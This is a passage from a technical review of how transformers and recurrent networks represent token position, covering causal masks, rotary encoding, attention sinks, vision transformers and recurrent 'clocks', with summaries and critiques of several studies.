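Before training, the similarity score was at least 0.97 in every layer on every task. Training therefore weakens a pattern that the architecture already produces, most of all in the later layers. The pattern is also weaker when the initial weights are ten times the usual size. Attention is then far from uniform, and the score after the first layer is only 0.55. A model without a causal mask did not have the pattern.

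Zuo and colleagues also trained separate probes on the hidden state, its variance, and its cosine similarity with the hidden state at the last position. The cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer. This comparison favours it, because all texts had 32 tokens, which made the last position a fixed reference point. Under the mask, earlier positions can't access the last hidden state, but the last position could use the similarity to estimate how far back another token is. Since neither similarity nor variance predicted position perfectly, they conclude that the two probably can't fully explain how their models solve tasks that depend on position.

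### Signals that averaging misses

Of these mechanisms, only the counting head contributes to the positional component. It writes 1/t in every text, so the average hidden state at position t contains 1/t. The other two signals disappear from the average. A mean of independent vectors is shorter at late positions, but it points in a different direction in each text. If the vectors average to zero over many texts, so do their means at every position.

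An appendix by Dong and colleagues gives a more general version. If the values have the same average u at every position and attention is uniform, the average output at position t is

(1/t)(u + u + … + u) = u

The positional component would then be identical at every position, even though a probe could estimate position from the norm of each hidden state. Consistent with this, Zuo and colleagues found that a probe on the hidden states of untrained models failed when it was trained on texts with the digits 5 to 9 and tested on texts with 0 to 4. The probe still worked when it used cosines, which don't depend on a fixed positional direction.

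A non-linear layer can convert a change in variance into a change in the average. If a unit replaces negative inputs with zero, and its input follows a normal distribution with mean zero, its average output is about 0.4 times the input's standard deviation. The average output therefore falls as the variance shrinks.

Dong and colleagues describe another way to create a positional component. A head only has to attend more to some tokens than to others, with no need for a marker or for a non-linear layer after attention. Suppose that each token has the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that its alignment score equals its value for every query. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its average output is 0. Position 2 attends more to the +1 when the two tokens differ, which raises the average to 0.38. The average is 0.54 at position 3 and 0.62 at position 4, and then slowly approaches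 0.76.

This example changes quickly over the first few positions and hardly at all later. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation and in language models.

### From the first tokens to the rest

They made their main model without an encoding by removing the rotary encoding from a pretrained TinyLlama and training it on another 50 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 7.56, compared with 6.06 for the rotary version after the same further training. The model could therefore largely adapt to losing its encoding, although the gap was larger than the small ones Haviv and colleagues found with models trained without an encoding from the start.

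After the first layer of this model, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional components. By the seventh layer, the components were distinct at all positions. To find out where the later ones came from, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the value vectors in attention and recalculated the positional components beyond position 256:

| Part removed | Perplexity | Cosine with original components |
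|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 1.00 |
| Position, first four tokens | over 1,000 | −0.18 |
| Everything but position, first four tokens | 8.20 | 1.00 |
| Position, tokens 4 to 256 | 13.36 | 0.91 |
| Everything but position, tokens 4 to 256 | 10.55 | 0.95 |

The later positional components depend almost entirely on those of the first four tokens, and barely on the words in those positions. In the rotary version, removing the positional component from the first four tokens left a cosine of 0.85, because that model has another source of positional information. The same removal had a less extreme effect on a model trained from scratch without an encoding, with a cosine of 0.69, but it still raised perplexity from 11 to 264. The strong dependence on the first tokens therefore doesn't come only from removing an encoding from a trained model.

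Limiting how far back each token can attend shows how information from the start of the text spreads through the layers. In a model without position encodings, where each token could attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, the number of distinct positional components grew by about 512 with each layer. The positions this information had not yet reached all had nearly the same component.

The model also uses these positional components. In many language models, most positions give a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, called an attention sink. When Dong and colleagues removed the positional components from queries and keys, attention to the first tokens dropped sharply and attention no longer declined with distance. These experiments show that trained models form and use positional components without an encoding, but not whether the original difference between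 the first tokens comes from a counting head, a preference for certain tokens, or both.

### Past the training length

The positional components of a model without an encoding can take on values that never occurred in training, even though the model has no table of position vectors that could run out. Dong and colleagues trained their models on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Beyond that length, the positional components of the model without an encoding quickly became unlike any earlier ones, and the attention sink disappeared. The model's perplexity on a collection of books rose from 11.92 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

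Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with no encoding on 1,024-token sequences of computer code. Omitting the encoding delayed this model's failure on longer inputs but did not prevent it. On one group of files, its perplexity was 2.19 at the training length and 2.12 at 1,400 tokens, where a rotary model's had reached 252. On a group of longer files, its perplexity rose from 2.40 at 1,400 tokens to 4.58 at 1,600.

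If abnormal positional components cause the failure, replacing them should help. Dong and colleagues stretched the components from the first 2,048 positions over a longer range, so that position 4,000, for example, received roughly the component from position 2,000. They replaced the components only in the fourth layer, left the first four tokens unchanged and slightly enlarged the new components. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58.

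Multiplying all alignment scores by 1.2 worked almost as well, with a perplexity of 17.05. This sharpens attention, which probably offsets the weight the first tokens lose as more tokens enter the softmax. It also stretched the positional components without directly replacing them, so the one that had been at position 2,048 now appeared about 2.6 times as far into the text. Rescaling only the scores between the first tokens and the rest stretched the components by a factor of 2.4, which is further evidence that later positions depend on the first few.

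Because the replacement removes only the average at each position, its effect is strong evidence that the positional component causes much of the failure. It doesn't make the longer context useful, though, since perplexity at 4,096 tokens was still higher than the original model's at 2,048. It also raised perplexity at 2,048 tokens to 13.54. At 8,192 tokens, the best replacement gave a perplexity of 73.79, worse than the 46.59 from rescaled scores. In the model trained from scratch, replacement reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5, close to its original 29.0 at the training length.

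## Where does absolute position come from when only relative position is encoded?

Most current language models use a position encoding, usually rotary, that gives attention only the distance between two tokens and adds nothing to the hidden states. Llama 2 uses such an encoding, yet its average hidden states still vary with position, though less than GPT-2's. The causal mask explains part of this variation, as it does in models without any position encoding. Rotary encoding is another source of absolute position, because a token's absolute position is its distance from the start of the text.

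### Why rotation leaves only the offset

Rotary encoding acts on queries and keys just before attention compares them. It splits each vector into pairs of entries and treats every pair as a point in a plane. The rotation R(φ) turns such a point by the angle φ:

R(φ)(a, b) = (a cos φ − b sin φ, a sin φ + b cos φ)

For a pair that turns by θ per token, the query at position i becomes R(iθ)q and the key at position j becomes R(jθ)k. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, derive the dot product as follows:

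(R(iθ)q) · (R(jθ)k) = qᵀ R(iθ)ᵀ R(jθ) k = qᵀ R((j − i)θ) k

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and successive rotations add their angles. The alignment score is the sum of this expression over all pairs, so i and j affect it only through their difference.

Suppose q and k are both (1, 0) and θ is 0.5. A query at position 5 turns by 2.5 radians and a key at position 3 by 1.5 radians, which leaves an angle of 1 radian between them and a dot product of 0.54. At positions 105 and 103 both vectors turn much further, but the angle between them is still 1 radian.

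Pair c turns by θ_c radians per token. The speeds are those of the sinusoidal encoding, from 1 radian down to about 1/10,000.

The layer uses the rotated vectors only to compute attention weights. It averages the values without rotating them, so no position vector enters the residual stream. The word "dog" enters the first layer with the same hidden state at position 2 and at position 200. Any information about absolute position in later layers has to come from differences in attention weights between positions.

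### A sum that stops at the start of the text

Softmax makes the attention weights depend on absolute position even when the scores don't. In a head whose scores depend only on distance, the exponential of the score might halve with each step back, starting from 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its softmax denominator is 1. The denominator is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the second token and 1.75 for the third, and it approaches 2 for later tokens. A token's weight on itself therefore falls from 1 at the first position to 0.67 at the second and 0.57 at the third, and approaches 0.5.

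Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this as one of two sources of absolute position. If f(r) is the score at distance r, the weight that position t gives to the token r steps back is

w = exp(f(r)) / Z_t, with Z_t = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t−1))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has t terms. If the sum converges, as it does in the example, the effect fades quickly. The tenth token's weight on itself is already 0.5005.

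Different weights change the output only if the values differ, as the previous section explained for texts made of one repeated token. A marker at the start of the text has a value that differs from the others. In the halving example, the weight on this first token at position t is 1/(2^t − 1), which gives 1, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.07 at the first four positions. The marker's share of the output therefore depends on t. If the scores did not fall with distance, this share would be 1/t, the same signal as in the counting head.

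Stacking layers strengthens the influence of the first token. In the example, the third token's output after one layer contains 14% of the first token's value. If later layers average with the same weights, this share rises to 32% after the second layer and 48% after the third. (These figures leave out the residual stream, which would slow the change.) The share grows because every later token receives information from the first token at each layer, while the causal mask prevents the first token from receiving any from them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses how this effect competes with a preference for nearby tokens. Rotary encoding can create such a preference within one layer, though a weaker one than an explicit distance penalty creates. Across layers, the causal mask counteracts it, so deeper models favour the first tokens more.

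### The first position's closed path

The second source that Ruscio and colleagues describe is the hidden state of the first token itself, at what they call position 0. Under a causal mask this token attends only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1 whatever the score. Its state at each layer is therefore a fixed function of its state at the layer before:

x_0^(ℓ+1) = G_ℓ(x_0^(ℓ))

Here G_ℓ stands for everything layer ℓ does. The first position's path from the embedding to the last layer depends on no other token. Llama and Mistral models place the same marker at the start of every text, so their first position always goes through the same states.

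Ruscio and colleagues checked this with eight texts and found a standard deviation of exactly zero at every layer they measured. The mask guarantees that result, so it confirms the reasoning but doesn't show what training produced. The size of the states is a better indication of that. In Llama-3.2-3B, the marker's vector grows from a length of 1.1 as an embedding to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the typical length in the middle of a text.

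The first token is usually also the attention sink. To test whether the sink depends on the start marker or on the first position, Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker eight places into the text. The head that attended to it most then gave it 92% of the attention from later tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral. But the first position in Llama still received 59%. Replacing the marker with an uncommon word reduced attention to the first position to below 5% in Llama. Qwen-2.5-3B doesn't add a marker, and its sink forms on whatever word comes first. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that sinks attach to a token rather than a position, which fits Llama better than Qwen.

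In Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral, the heads that attend most to the sink add a more consistent vector to the residual stream across texts than the heads that attend least. In Llama, the outputs of the 10% of heads that attend most to the first position had an average cosine of 0.66 between texts, compared with 0.14 for the 10% that attend least. For Mistral, the figures were 0.49 and 0.06. In Qwen, where the first word varies, the heads that attend most to the first position were no more consistent than those that attend least.

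A vector that recurs in every text remains after averaging, so it belongs to the positional component. If it always had the same strength, it would only shift every average by the same amount. But rotary scores depend on distance, and the distance to the first token is different at every position, so the vector's strength can change with absolute position. This fits the experiment of Dong and colleagues, in which removing the positional component from only the first four tokens doubled the perplexity of a rotary model.

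### How much reaches the attention scores

To measure absolute position in trained rotary models, Ruscio and colleagues predicted each attention score in two ways. The first regression has one free parameter for every distance between query and key. The second also includes the positions i and j themselves. Their measure of leakage is the gain in explained variance:

ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance alone)

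Giving every distance its own parameter matters because rotary scores are sums of cosines. A straight line in distance would fit them badly, and the regression might then attribute the error to absolute position.

They applied the measure to 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, first with the causal mask and then without it:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
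| Mean leakage, with mask | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Mean leakage, without mask | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share left without mask | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| First five positions, with mask | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| First five positions, without mask | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On average, absolute position adds less than 2% to the explained variance, but it adds 25% to 31% for queries among the first five tokens. It adds little beyond the first 25 tokens. Word frequencies are unlikely to cause this effect, because Llama's mean leakage was nearly the same on random tokens as on ordinary text.

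Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part of the leakage that disappears without the mask to the softmax denominator, and the part that remains to the residual stream. This assumes that the two parts add up, which they check only indirectly. The assumption may not hold, because the models were trained with a mask and removing it changes every hidden state after the first attention layer. As support, they note that two ways of disabling the rotations raise the leakage by similar factors, 2.9 and 2.7 in Llama and 2.1 for both in Mistral. The factors differ more in Qwen, at 3.2 and 2.4.

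A more basic problem with the division is that, without a mask, the softmax denominator has the same number of terms at every position, but their sum can still vary. If the exponentials halve with each step in both directions and the text has five tokens, the denominators are 1.94, 2.38, 2.5, 2.38 and 1.94, because tokens near either end have fewer close neighbours. Removing the mask therefore doesn't remove the softmax effect, although Ruscio and colleagues assume it does, and some of what remains may come from the ends of the text.

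Several of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. A layer's scores come before its softmax, so the mask can affect them only through earlier layers and can't affect the first layer's scores at all. The share left without the mask should therefore be 100% in the first layer, but Ruscio and colleagues report about 50% for Mistral's first layer and between 15% and 30% for every layer of Qwen. This could be because they measured attention weights after the softmax. In Mistral, the share is at least about 50% in every layer, so the overall figure of 12% can't be an average across layers. The concentration in the first few positions is clear in all three models, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

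To test the role of the first token, they replaced the marker's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random word. With the mask removed, this replacement reduced leakage in the first five positions by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. This shows that the marker matters, but not that its closed path does, because without a mask the first position attends to the whole text, so its path is no longer closed. Part of the drop could also come directly from the marker's key. If the key produces unusual scores, the regression counts them as an effect of position, since the marker is always in the same place.

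Replacing the first state with an average of states from the middle of the text reduced the leakage by 22% when done only at layer 11, but increased it by 28% when done at every layer. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that replacing it at every layer made a normally constant state vary between texts, and that this variation registered as position in their regression.

They found no single location for the leakage. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction from which a probe could best read position lowered the leakage by 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads.

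### Images have edges

Vision transformers can show what happens when a model is also trained without a causal mask. They cut an image into patches, treat the patches as tokens and let each attend to all the others. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares four such models that add learned position vectors with four that use rotary encoding. All eight have 12 layers and split images into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. The rotary models rotate half of their pairs according to a patch's row and half according to its column.

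Neighbouring patches often look alike, which could be mistaken for positional information. Mannes and colleagues therefore shuffled the contents of the patches but kept the positional signal in place. They then measured the rank correlation between how similar two hidden states are and how close their positions are on the grid. The correlation is 1 if nearer positions always have more similar states and 0 if distance makes no difference.

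In the models with added vectors, this structure was present from the input. Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on the hidden states entering the third layer and found that about 20 of the features tracked position. Most responded to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, regardless of the image's content. In the main model, setting these features to zero reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.22, and it did not recover in any later layer.

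The models also use these features to classify images. Mannes and colleagues exchanged the features between patches of the same image, so that each patch carried the coordinates of another. As a control, they took the features from the same place in a different image, which disturbs the network in a similar way but leaves the coordinates correct. Accuracy fell 24 to 31 percentage points further in the first test than in the control. But these 20 features don't contain all the positional information. After the researchers removed them but restored everything the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, a linear probe could still identify a patch's exact place 57% to 93% of the time.

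In the rotary models, the correlation was near zero at the input and reached 68% to 100% of its peak by the fifth layer. A probe at that layer could identify a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the edge of the image, but only 14% to 56% at the centre. Guessing would give 7%. Attention can produce this pattern from relative position alone. A head that attends one patch to the left has no patch to attend to in the first column, and later layers can pass this information inwards one neighbourhood at a time.

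Besides the edge, absolute position can come from a few extra tokens in vision transformers that don't belong to any patch. These models don't rotate the extra tokens. An unrotated key behaves like a key at the origin of the grid, so a patch's score with it depends on the patch's absolute row and column. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention to the extra tokens, accuracy at the edge remained at 72% to 91%, but results at the centre got worse. In DINOv3, the correlation at the fifth layer fell from 0.95 to 0.19.

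Because rotary encoding acts in every layer, these models can recover position after losing it. When all rotations were switched off in the first six layers and restored afterwards, 50% to 71% of the grid structure returned by the last layer. The recovery depended partly on particular heads, most of which restored either rows or columns. One model's accuracy still fell from 84.6% to 70.5%, compared with 38.8% when the rotations stayed off throughout.

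A ninth model combined both encodings. Removing its rotations slightly improved a probe's accuracy at reading exact position, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered the model's classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. This model evidently can't substitute the absolute position in its hidden states for the relative distances that its heads normally use.

Only one added-encoding model and one rotary model in the comparison shared a training recipe, and both reached about 84.6% accuracy. They still differed in where position first appeared, which suggests that the encoding causes the difference. It is less certain that rotary models lack row and column features, because passing one rotary model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder changed the correlation by up to 0.21 before any feature was removed.

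Edges may help less in text, because a long text has only two ends and most of its tokens are far from both. In the small text encoders of Lequeu and colleagues, which also have no causal mask, the rotary version only weakly retained the large-scale structure of a document.

### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

A single rotary score has to reflect both content and distance. Barbero and colleagues studied how Gemma 7B, a Google language model, divides these roles among the 128 rotating pairs in each head. They first argue that rotary encoding does not necessarily make attention decay with distance, which is a common explanation of why it works. Scores do decay if queries and keys are constant vectors that point the same way before rotation, but for random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance,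 there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance.

A head can use this to attend to the previous token. Let all keys be the same, and let the query be turned so that it matches a key one step back. With one pair that turns by 1 radian per token, the score at distance r could be

10 cos(r − 1)

At distances 0 to 3 this gives scores of 5.4, 10, 5.4 and −4.2, so the previous token receives 98% of the weight among these four. But the cosine nearly repeats after six tokens, so the score is back to 9.6 at distance 7. A second pair that turns by 0.5 radians per token solves this problem, because it adds 10 at distance 1 but −9.9 at distance 7.

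Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can attend to the current or previous token as sharply as desired, for sequences up to any fixed length. A head without a positional encoding can't do this for every text, because repeated tokens can receive identical scores. Gemma appears to have learned almost the same construction. In its first layer, one head attends to the current token and another to the previous token, and both stand out because they rely on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions.

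Slow pairs are better for matching content. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns only 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which reduces the dot product of two aligned vectors by 0.5%. A match therefore counts almost equally at any distance within a few thousand tokens. After about 31,000 tokens, though, the pair has made half a turn, and the same match lowers the score. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably pick out one token in a long enough text. They suggest this is why Llama 3, which accepts 128,000 tokens, replaces the sinusoidal formula's constant of 10,000 with 500,000.

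In Gemma, most of the length of queries and keys is in the slow pairs. A pair's lengths limit how much it can contribute to a score, but don't show how much it affects attention. Examples are more informative, such as a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the start. The head seems to use fast pairs to detect whether an apostrophe is the previous token and a band of slow pairs to find the marker.

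If slow pairs mainly carry content, their rotation should be unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters in which some pairs did not rotate. The table gives their perplexity on two data sets:

| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
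| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs did no harm, as predicted, but it improved the results by at most 0.5%. Stopping the fastest quarter also slightly improved the result on Wikipedia, so that data set alone hardly distinguishes the two changes. The models processed at most 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for the slow pairs to turn far, so the experiment doesn't test the predicted advantage in long texts.

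### Words that shift the preferred distance

Even within one pair, rotary encoding mixes content with position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, show this by describing each pair by its length μ and its angle φ before rotation. The score of a query at position t and a key at position s becomes

a_ts = Σ_c μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ_c + φ_k − φ_q)

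where the lengths and angles differ from pair to pair. Both come from the hidden state, so content sets the angles as well as the lengths. Suppose a pair turns by 0.1 radians per token and the query's angle is 0. A key with an angle of 0 gives the highest score at distance 0, but a key with an angle of 0.5 gives it five tokens back. Changing the word can thus change the distance that the head prefers, in addition to how strongly it responds.

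Their alternative, PoPE, removes the two content angles. It passes each entry of the query and key through softplus, a smooth function with only positive outputs, and uses the result as a length. The angle then depends only on position, plus a learned constant for each frequency:

a_ts = Σ_c μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ_c + δ_c)

Each entry now has its own frequency, so there are twice as many as in rotary encoding.

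Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared rotary and PoPE models on a task that requires finding a letter by content and then moving a given distance. The model receives a string of letters, one letter from it and an offset such as −3, and must output the letter three places to the left of the given one. Over three training runs, rotary models averaged 11% accuracy and PoPE models 95%. This doesn't prove that a rotary model can't represent the solution. Gemma's apostrophe head also depends on both content and distance, although its distance is always one token.

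The gains in language modelling were much smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in models with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in models with 774 million. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from separating content and position. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced softplus with a function that sets negative inputs to zero, the smallest model's perplexity returned to 21.55. That version also prevents content from changing the angle, so the separation alone can't explain the improvement.

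### A separate path for content

Multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced to save memory, divides the key itself into two parts. The layer compresses each hidden state into a short vector and computes the values and one part of the keys from it, without rotation. It computes the other part of the keys directly from the hidden state and rotates it. An alignment score is therefore the sum of an unrotated term and a rotary term:

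a_ij = q_content · k_content + q_rotaryᵀ R(j − i) k_rotary

Here R(j − i) stands for the rotations of all pairs in the rotary part. The design doesn't keep content out of that part, since its queries and keys also come from hidden states. It also doesn't keep position out of the compressed vector, because by the second layer the hidden states already contain positional information from earlier attention.

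S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, examined what the compressed vector contains in a model with 114 million parameters, compared with 236 billion in DeepSeek-V2, which uses the same mechanism. Their model compresses 512 entries to 128, and each head uses 48 entries for the unrotated comparison and 16 for the rotary one. They trained it once on web text, code and mathematics, then on simple children's stories, and tested it on such stories.

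Linear probes at one of the middle layers gave these accuracies:

| Property | Full hidden state | Compressed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Which token it is | 96.5% | 73.4% |
| Position (16 ranges) | 37.2% | 21.7% |

S and colleagues conclude that the compressed vector preserves content and discards position. The claim about content is only partly right, since accuracy on token identity falls by a quarter. The perfect result for characters may also be less impressive than it looks, because most words in a story are not characters and a probe that always predicted "no" could score well.

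Position declines more than the other properties, but it doesn't disappear. The probe on the compressed vector reached 13% to 22% accuracy across the tested layers, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy on the full hidden state was only 37%, so there was little linearly readable position to discard. Without a comparable model that uses ordinary attention, it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the separate rotary path and how much from compressing 512 numbers into 128.

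The remaining positional information could still matter. Rotation affects only the attention weights, and the values come entirely from the compressed vector, so if a token's hidden state contains information about its absolute position, attention can pass that information to another token only through this vector. S and colleagues did not test whether removing the remaining positional information changes the model's predictions.

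## How do recurrent networks keep track of position?

A recurrent network can track position without a position signal in its input, because its hidden state can change in a regular way from step to step, like the hand of a clock. But the same hidden state also has to store information about earlier words. These two uses interfere with each other, which is easiest to see in a linear network, where the positional component, the content component and the remainder all have exact formulas.

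### Earlier words go into the remainder

Suppose the hidden state follows

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

where the matrix A carries the old state forward and B adds the new word. Writing out the earlier steps gives

h_t = A^t h_0 + B x_t + A B x_(t−1) + A² B x_(t−2) + … + A^(t−1) B x_1

Suppose also that the words are independent of one another and that every position has the same average input x̄. Averaging the update over many texts then gives

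μ_t = A μ_(t−1) + B x̄

So the positional component follows the same rule as the hidden state, with the average word in place of the actual one. The content component and the remainder are

χ_x = B (x − x̄)

Δh_t = A B (x_(t−1) − x̄) + A² B (x_(t−2) − x̄) + …

Only the current word counts as content, and the remainder contains all the earlier words. In the attention-only encoder, by contrast, the remainder could contain only interactions between a word and its own position.

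In real text, however, words are not independent. "York" often follows "New", so the average state at "York" includes some of the effect of "New", and the method counts this as the content of "York".

The formulas also show how a zero-input trajectory can differ from the positional component. When every input is zero, the state is A^t h_0, but μ_t also includes the average word's contribution from every step so far. In a feed-forward encoder, the average word enters each state only once. A close match between the zero-input trajectory and the positional component is therefore more informative in a recurrent network.

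### Remembering words or keeping time

Let A rotate a plane by an angle θ and multiply lengths by r, which is at most 1. After k steps, a word's contribution has shrunk to r^k of its original length and r^(2k) of its original variance. The content variance at step t is therefore proportional to

1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r^(2(t−1)) = (1 − r^(2t)) / (1 − r²)

The 1 at the start of the sum comes from the current word. If r is below 1, the current word's share of the total approaches 1 − r².

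The positional component, meanwhile, turns around the fixed point μ* = (I − A)^(−1) B x̄:

μ_t − μ* = A^t (h_0 − μ*)

Each step rotates this difference by θ and multiplies its length by r. The table shows what is left of a clock that starts at a distance of 1 from the fixed point:

| r | Current word's share in the long run | Size of the clock after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.000001 |
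| 0.9 | 19% | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

When r is small, the state mostly reflects the current word, but the clock fades within a few steps. Increasing r makes the clock last longer, along with the traces of earlier words. Even r = 1 doesn't give a reliable clock. If each word moves the state by about 0.1 in a random direction, the typical displacement after 100 words is 0.1 × √100 = 1. This is as large as the circle, so a single hidden state no longer shows how far the clock has turned.

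A small remainder can also contain a lot of information. Suppose the state is a single number, r is 1/3, and the three possible words add 0, 1 or 2. Every history of a given length then produces a different number, because the words act like digits in base 3. The current word accounts for 89% of the variance, but the other 11% is enough to identify every earlier word if the state is precise enough.

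### A separate clock

A network can avoid this conflict if part of its state ignores the input:

c_t = R(θ) c_(t−1)

m_t = A_m m_(t−1) + B_m x_t

Here R(θ) is a rotation, which leaves lengths unchanged. The clock c_t is the same in every text, so it belongs entirely to the positional component. The memory m_t can forget words quickly or slowly without affecting the clock. However, training does not have to give the clock and the memory separate units. If they share units, position and content can still occupy different directions, but those directions may not be perpendicular.

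If A_m is zero, the memory contains only the current word and the remainder disappears. If the network also has one clock for each frequency of the sinusoidal encoding, and each clock starts at the sine and cosine of zero, the network generates the same position vectors that Vaswani and colleagues computed from a formula. A linear feed-forward network that receives those vectors as input can have exactly the same hidden states, so one can't tell from the states alone whether a network received position as input or generated it.

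### Recurrent networks with attention

Aitken and colleagues also trained a recurrent version of their translation network. Its encoder and decoder have memory but receive no position vectors. The decoder starts from the encoder's final hidden state and uses the same dot-product attention as the attention-only network.

On one-to-one translation, the positional components of the encoder and decoder each trace an approximate circle. The two align most closely at the same step, and their dot product again provides nearly the whole alignment score. The decoder in this network mainly tracks position to direct attention, and its state has little direct effect on which word the network outputs. The readout receives that state along with the context vector, but the state adds roughly the same amount to the score of every word except the end marker.

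The encoder's remainder is negligible on this task, and a single scaled rotation could not make it so. For the current word to account for 95% of the content variance, r would have to be about 0.22, and the clock would shrink to less than a thousandth of its size within five steps. The trained network must therefore lose information about earlier words much faster than information about position, which is possible in a network with a separate clock.

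The zero-input trajectories support this explanation. The table gives their average relative distance from the network's normal states, with the attention-only results for comparison:

| | Recurrent with attention | Attention-only |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, encoder | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| One-to-one, decoder | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Extended SCAN, encoder | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Extended SCAN, decoder | 0.17 | 0.15 |

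The recurrent network follows nearly the same path even without any words as input, so the recurrence must produce most of the positional component. The match is somewhat worse than in the attention-only network, as expected if the average word's contributions build up over several steps. Any difference in the encoder's final state also carries over to the recurrent decoder.

Receiving the encoder's final state could help a recurrent decoder when the network has to reverse its output. That state depends on how many steps the encoder has taken, so the recurrent decoder can use it to determine the input's length, which the attention-only decoder cannot do.

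The balance between attention and recurrence also depends on the type of cell. Most of the results come from gated recurrent units (GRUs). In a network with long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, the decoder attended to the encoder's last state during its first few steps, so that state must have contained information about the first few words. The remainders were correspondingly larger. The LSTM network still translated every word correctly, so the task alone does not determine how much a network relies on recurrence.

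### Reading "run twice" as "run run"

On extended SCAN, the recurrent network uses its memory to handle commands such as "run twice". The encoder states at "twice" form three clusters, one for each verb that can precede it. Without their positional components, they are close to the states at the verbs themselves:

χ_twice + Δh_t ≈ χ_verb + Δh_(t−1)

The encoder represents "run twice" almost as if it were "run run", so at step 2 the decoder can attend to position 2 as usual and still produce the second RUN. The attention-only network instead has to lower the score of "twice" so that attention moves back to the verb.

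In this case the content component poorly reflects what the state represents. Suppose the three verbs have the content vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and each precedes "twice" equally often. After subtracting position, the average state at "twice" is then (0, 0), so the content component of "twice" is zero. The remainder contains all the information about the verb, which the decoder needs.

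### Without attention, a tree of histories

Aitken and colleagues' third network is recurrent but has no attention. The decoder's only information about the input is the encoder's final state, so this state must specify all the words and their order. With a vocabulary of three words, there are about 14 million possible 15-word inputs, and each needs a different translation.

The encoder states form a tree, with the final states as its leaves. All texts start from the same initial state, and each new word leads to a different branch. States at the same step still form clusters, and the nearest clusters belong to neighbouring steps, so there is a positional component. The zero-input trajectory follows that component closely here too, though Aitken and colleagues give no figure for this network.

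But the position and the current word reveal little about where in the tree a state is. The remainder has to distinguish all the histories that end in the same word, and Aitken and colleagues conclude that the decomposition gives little insight into this network. A network can therefore keep clear track of position even when position and content explain little of what it does.

Aitken and colleagues found that the decoder's states for two texts that differ only in their first word stay separate after the first step, even though the remaining outputs should be the same. The states could merge at that point, reversing the tree, but the decoder continues to carry information it no longer needs.

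### Fixed points and line attractors

Trained recurrent networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly near certain states. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) describes a method for finding these states and analysing the network around them. The states are fixed points, where the hidden state stays the same from one step to the next, and slow points, where it hardly changes. Sussillo and Barak used the method to work out how trained networks store three bits, generate a sine wave and compute a moving average.

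Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this approach to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for states h* that a zero input leaves almost unchanged, and approximated the network near each one by

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_(t−1) + J_inp x_t

where Δh is the distance from h* and the two matrices contain the derivatives of F. This is the linear network again, with J_rec in place of A and J_inp in place of B. A word's effect after k steps is J_rec^k J_inp x. Along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ, the effect changes by a factor of λ^k, so it lasts for roughly 1/|log |λ|| words.

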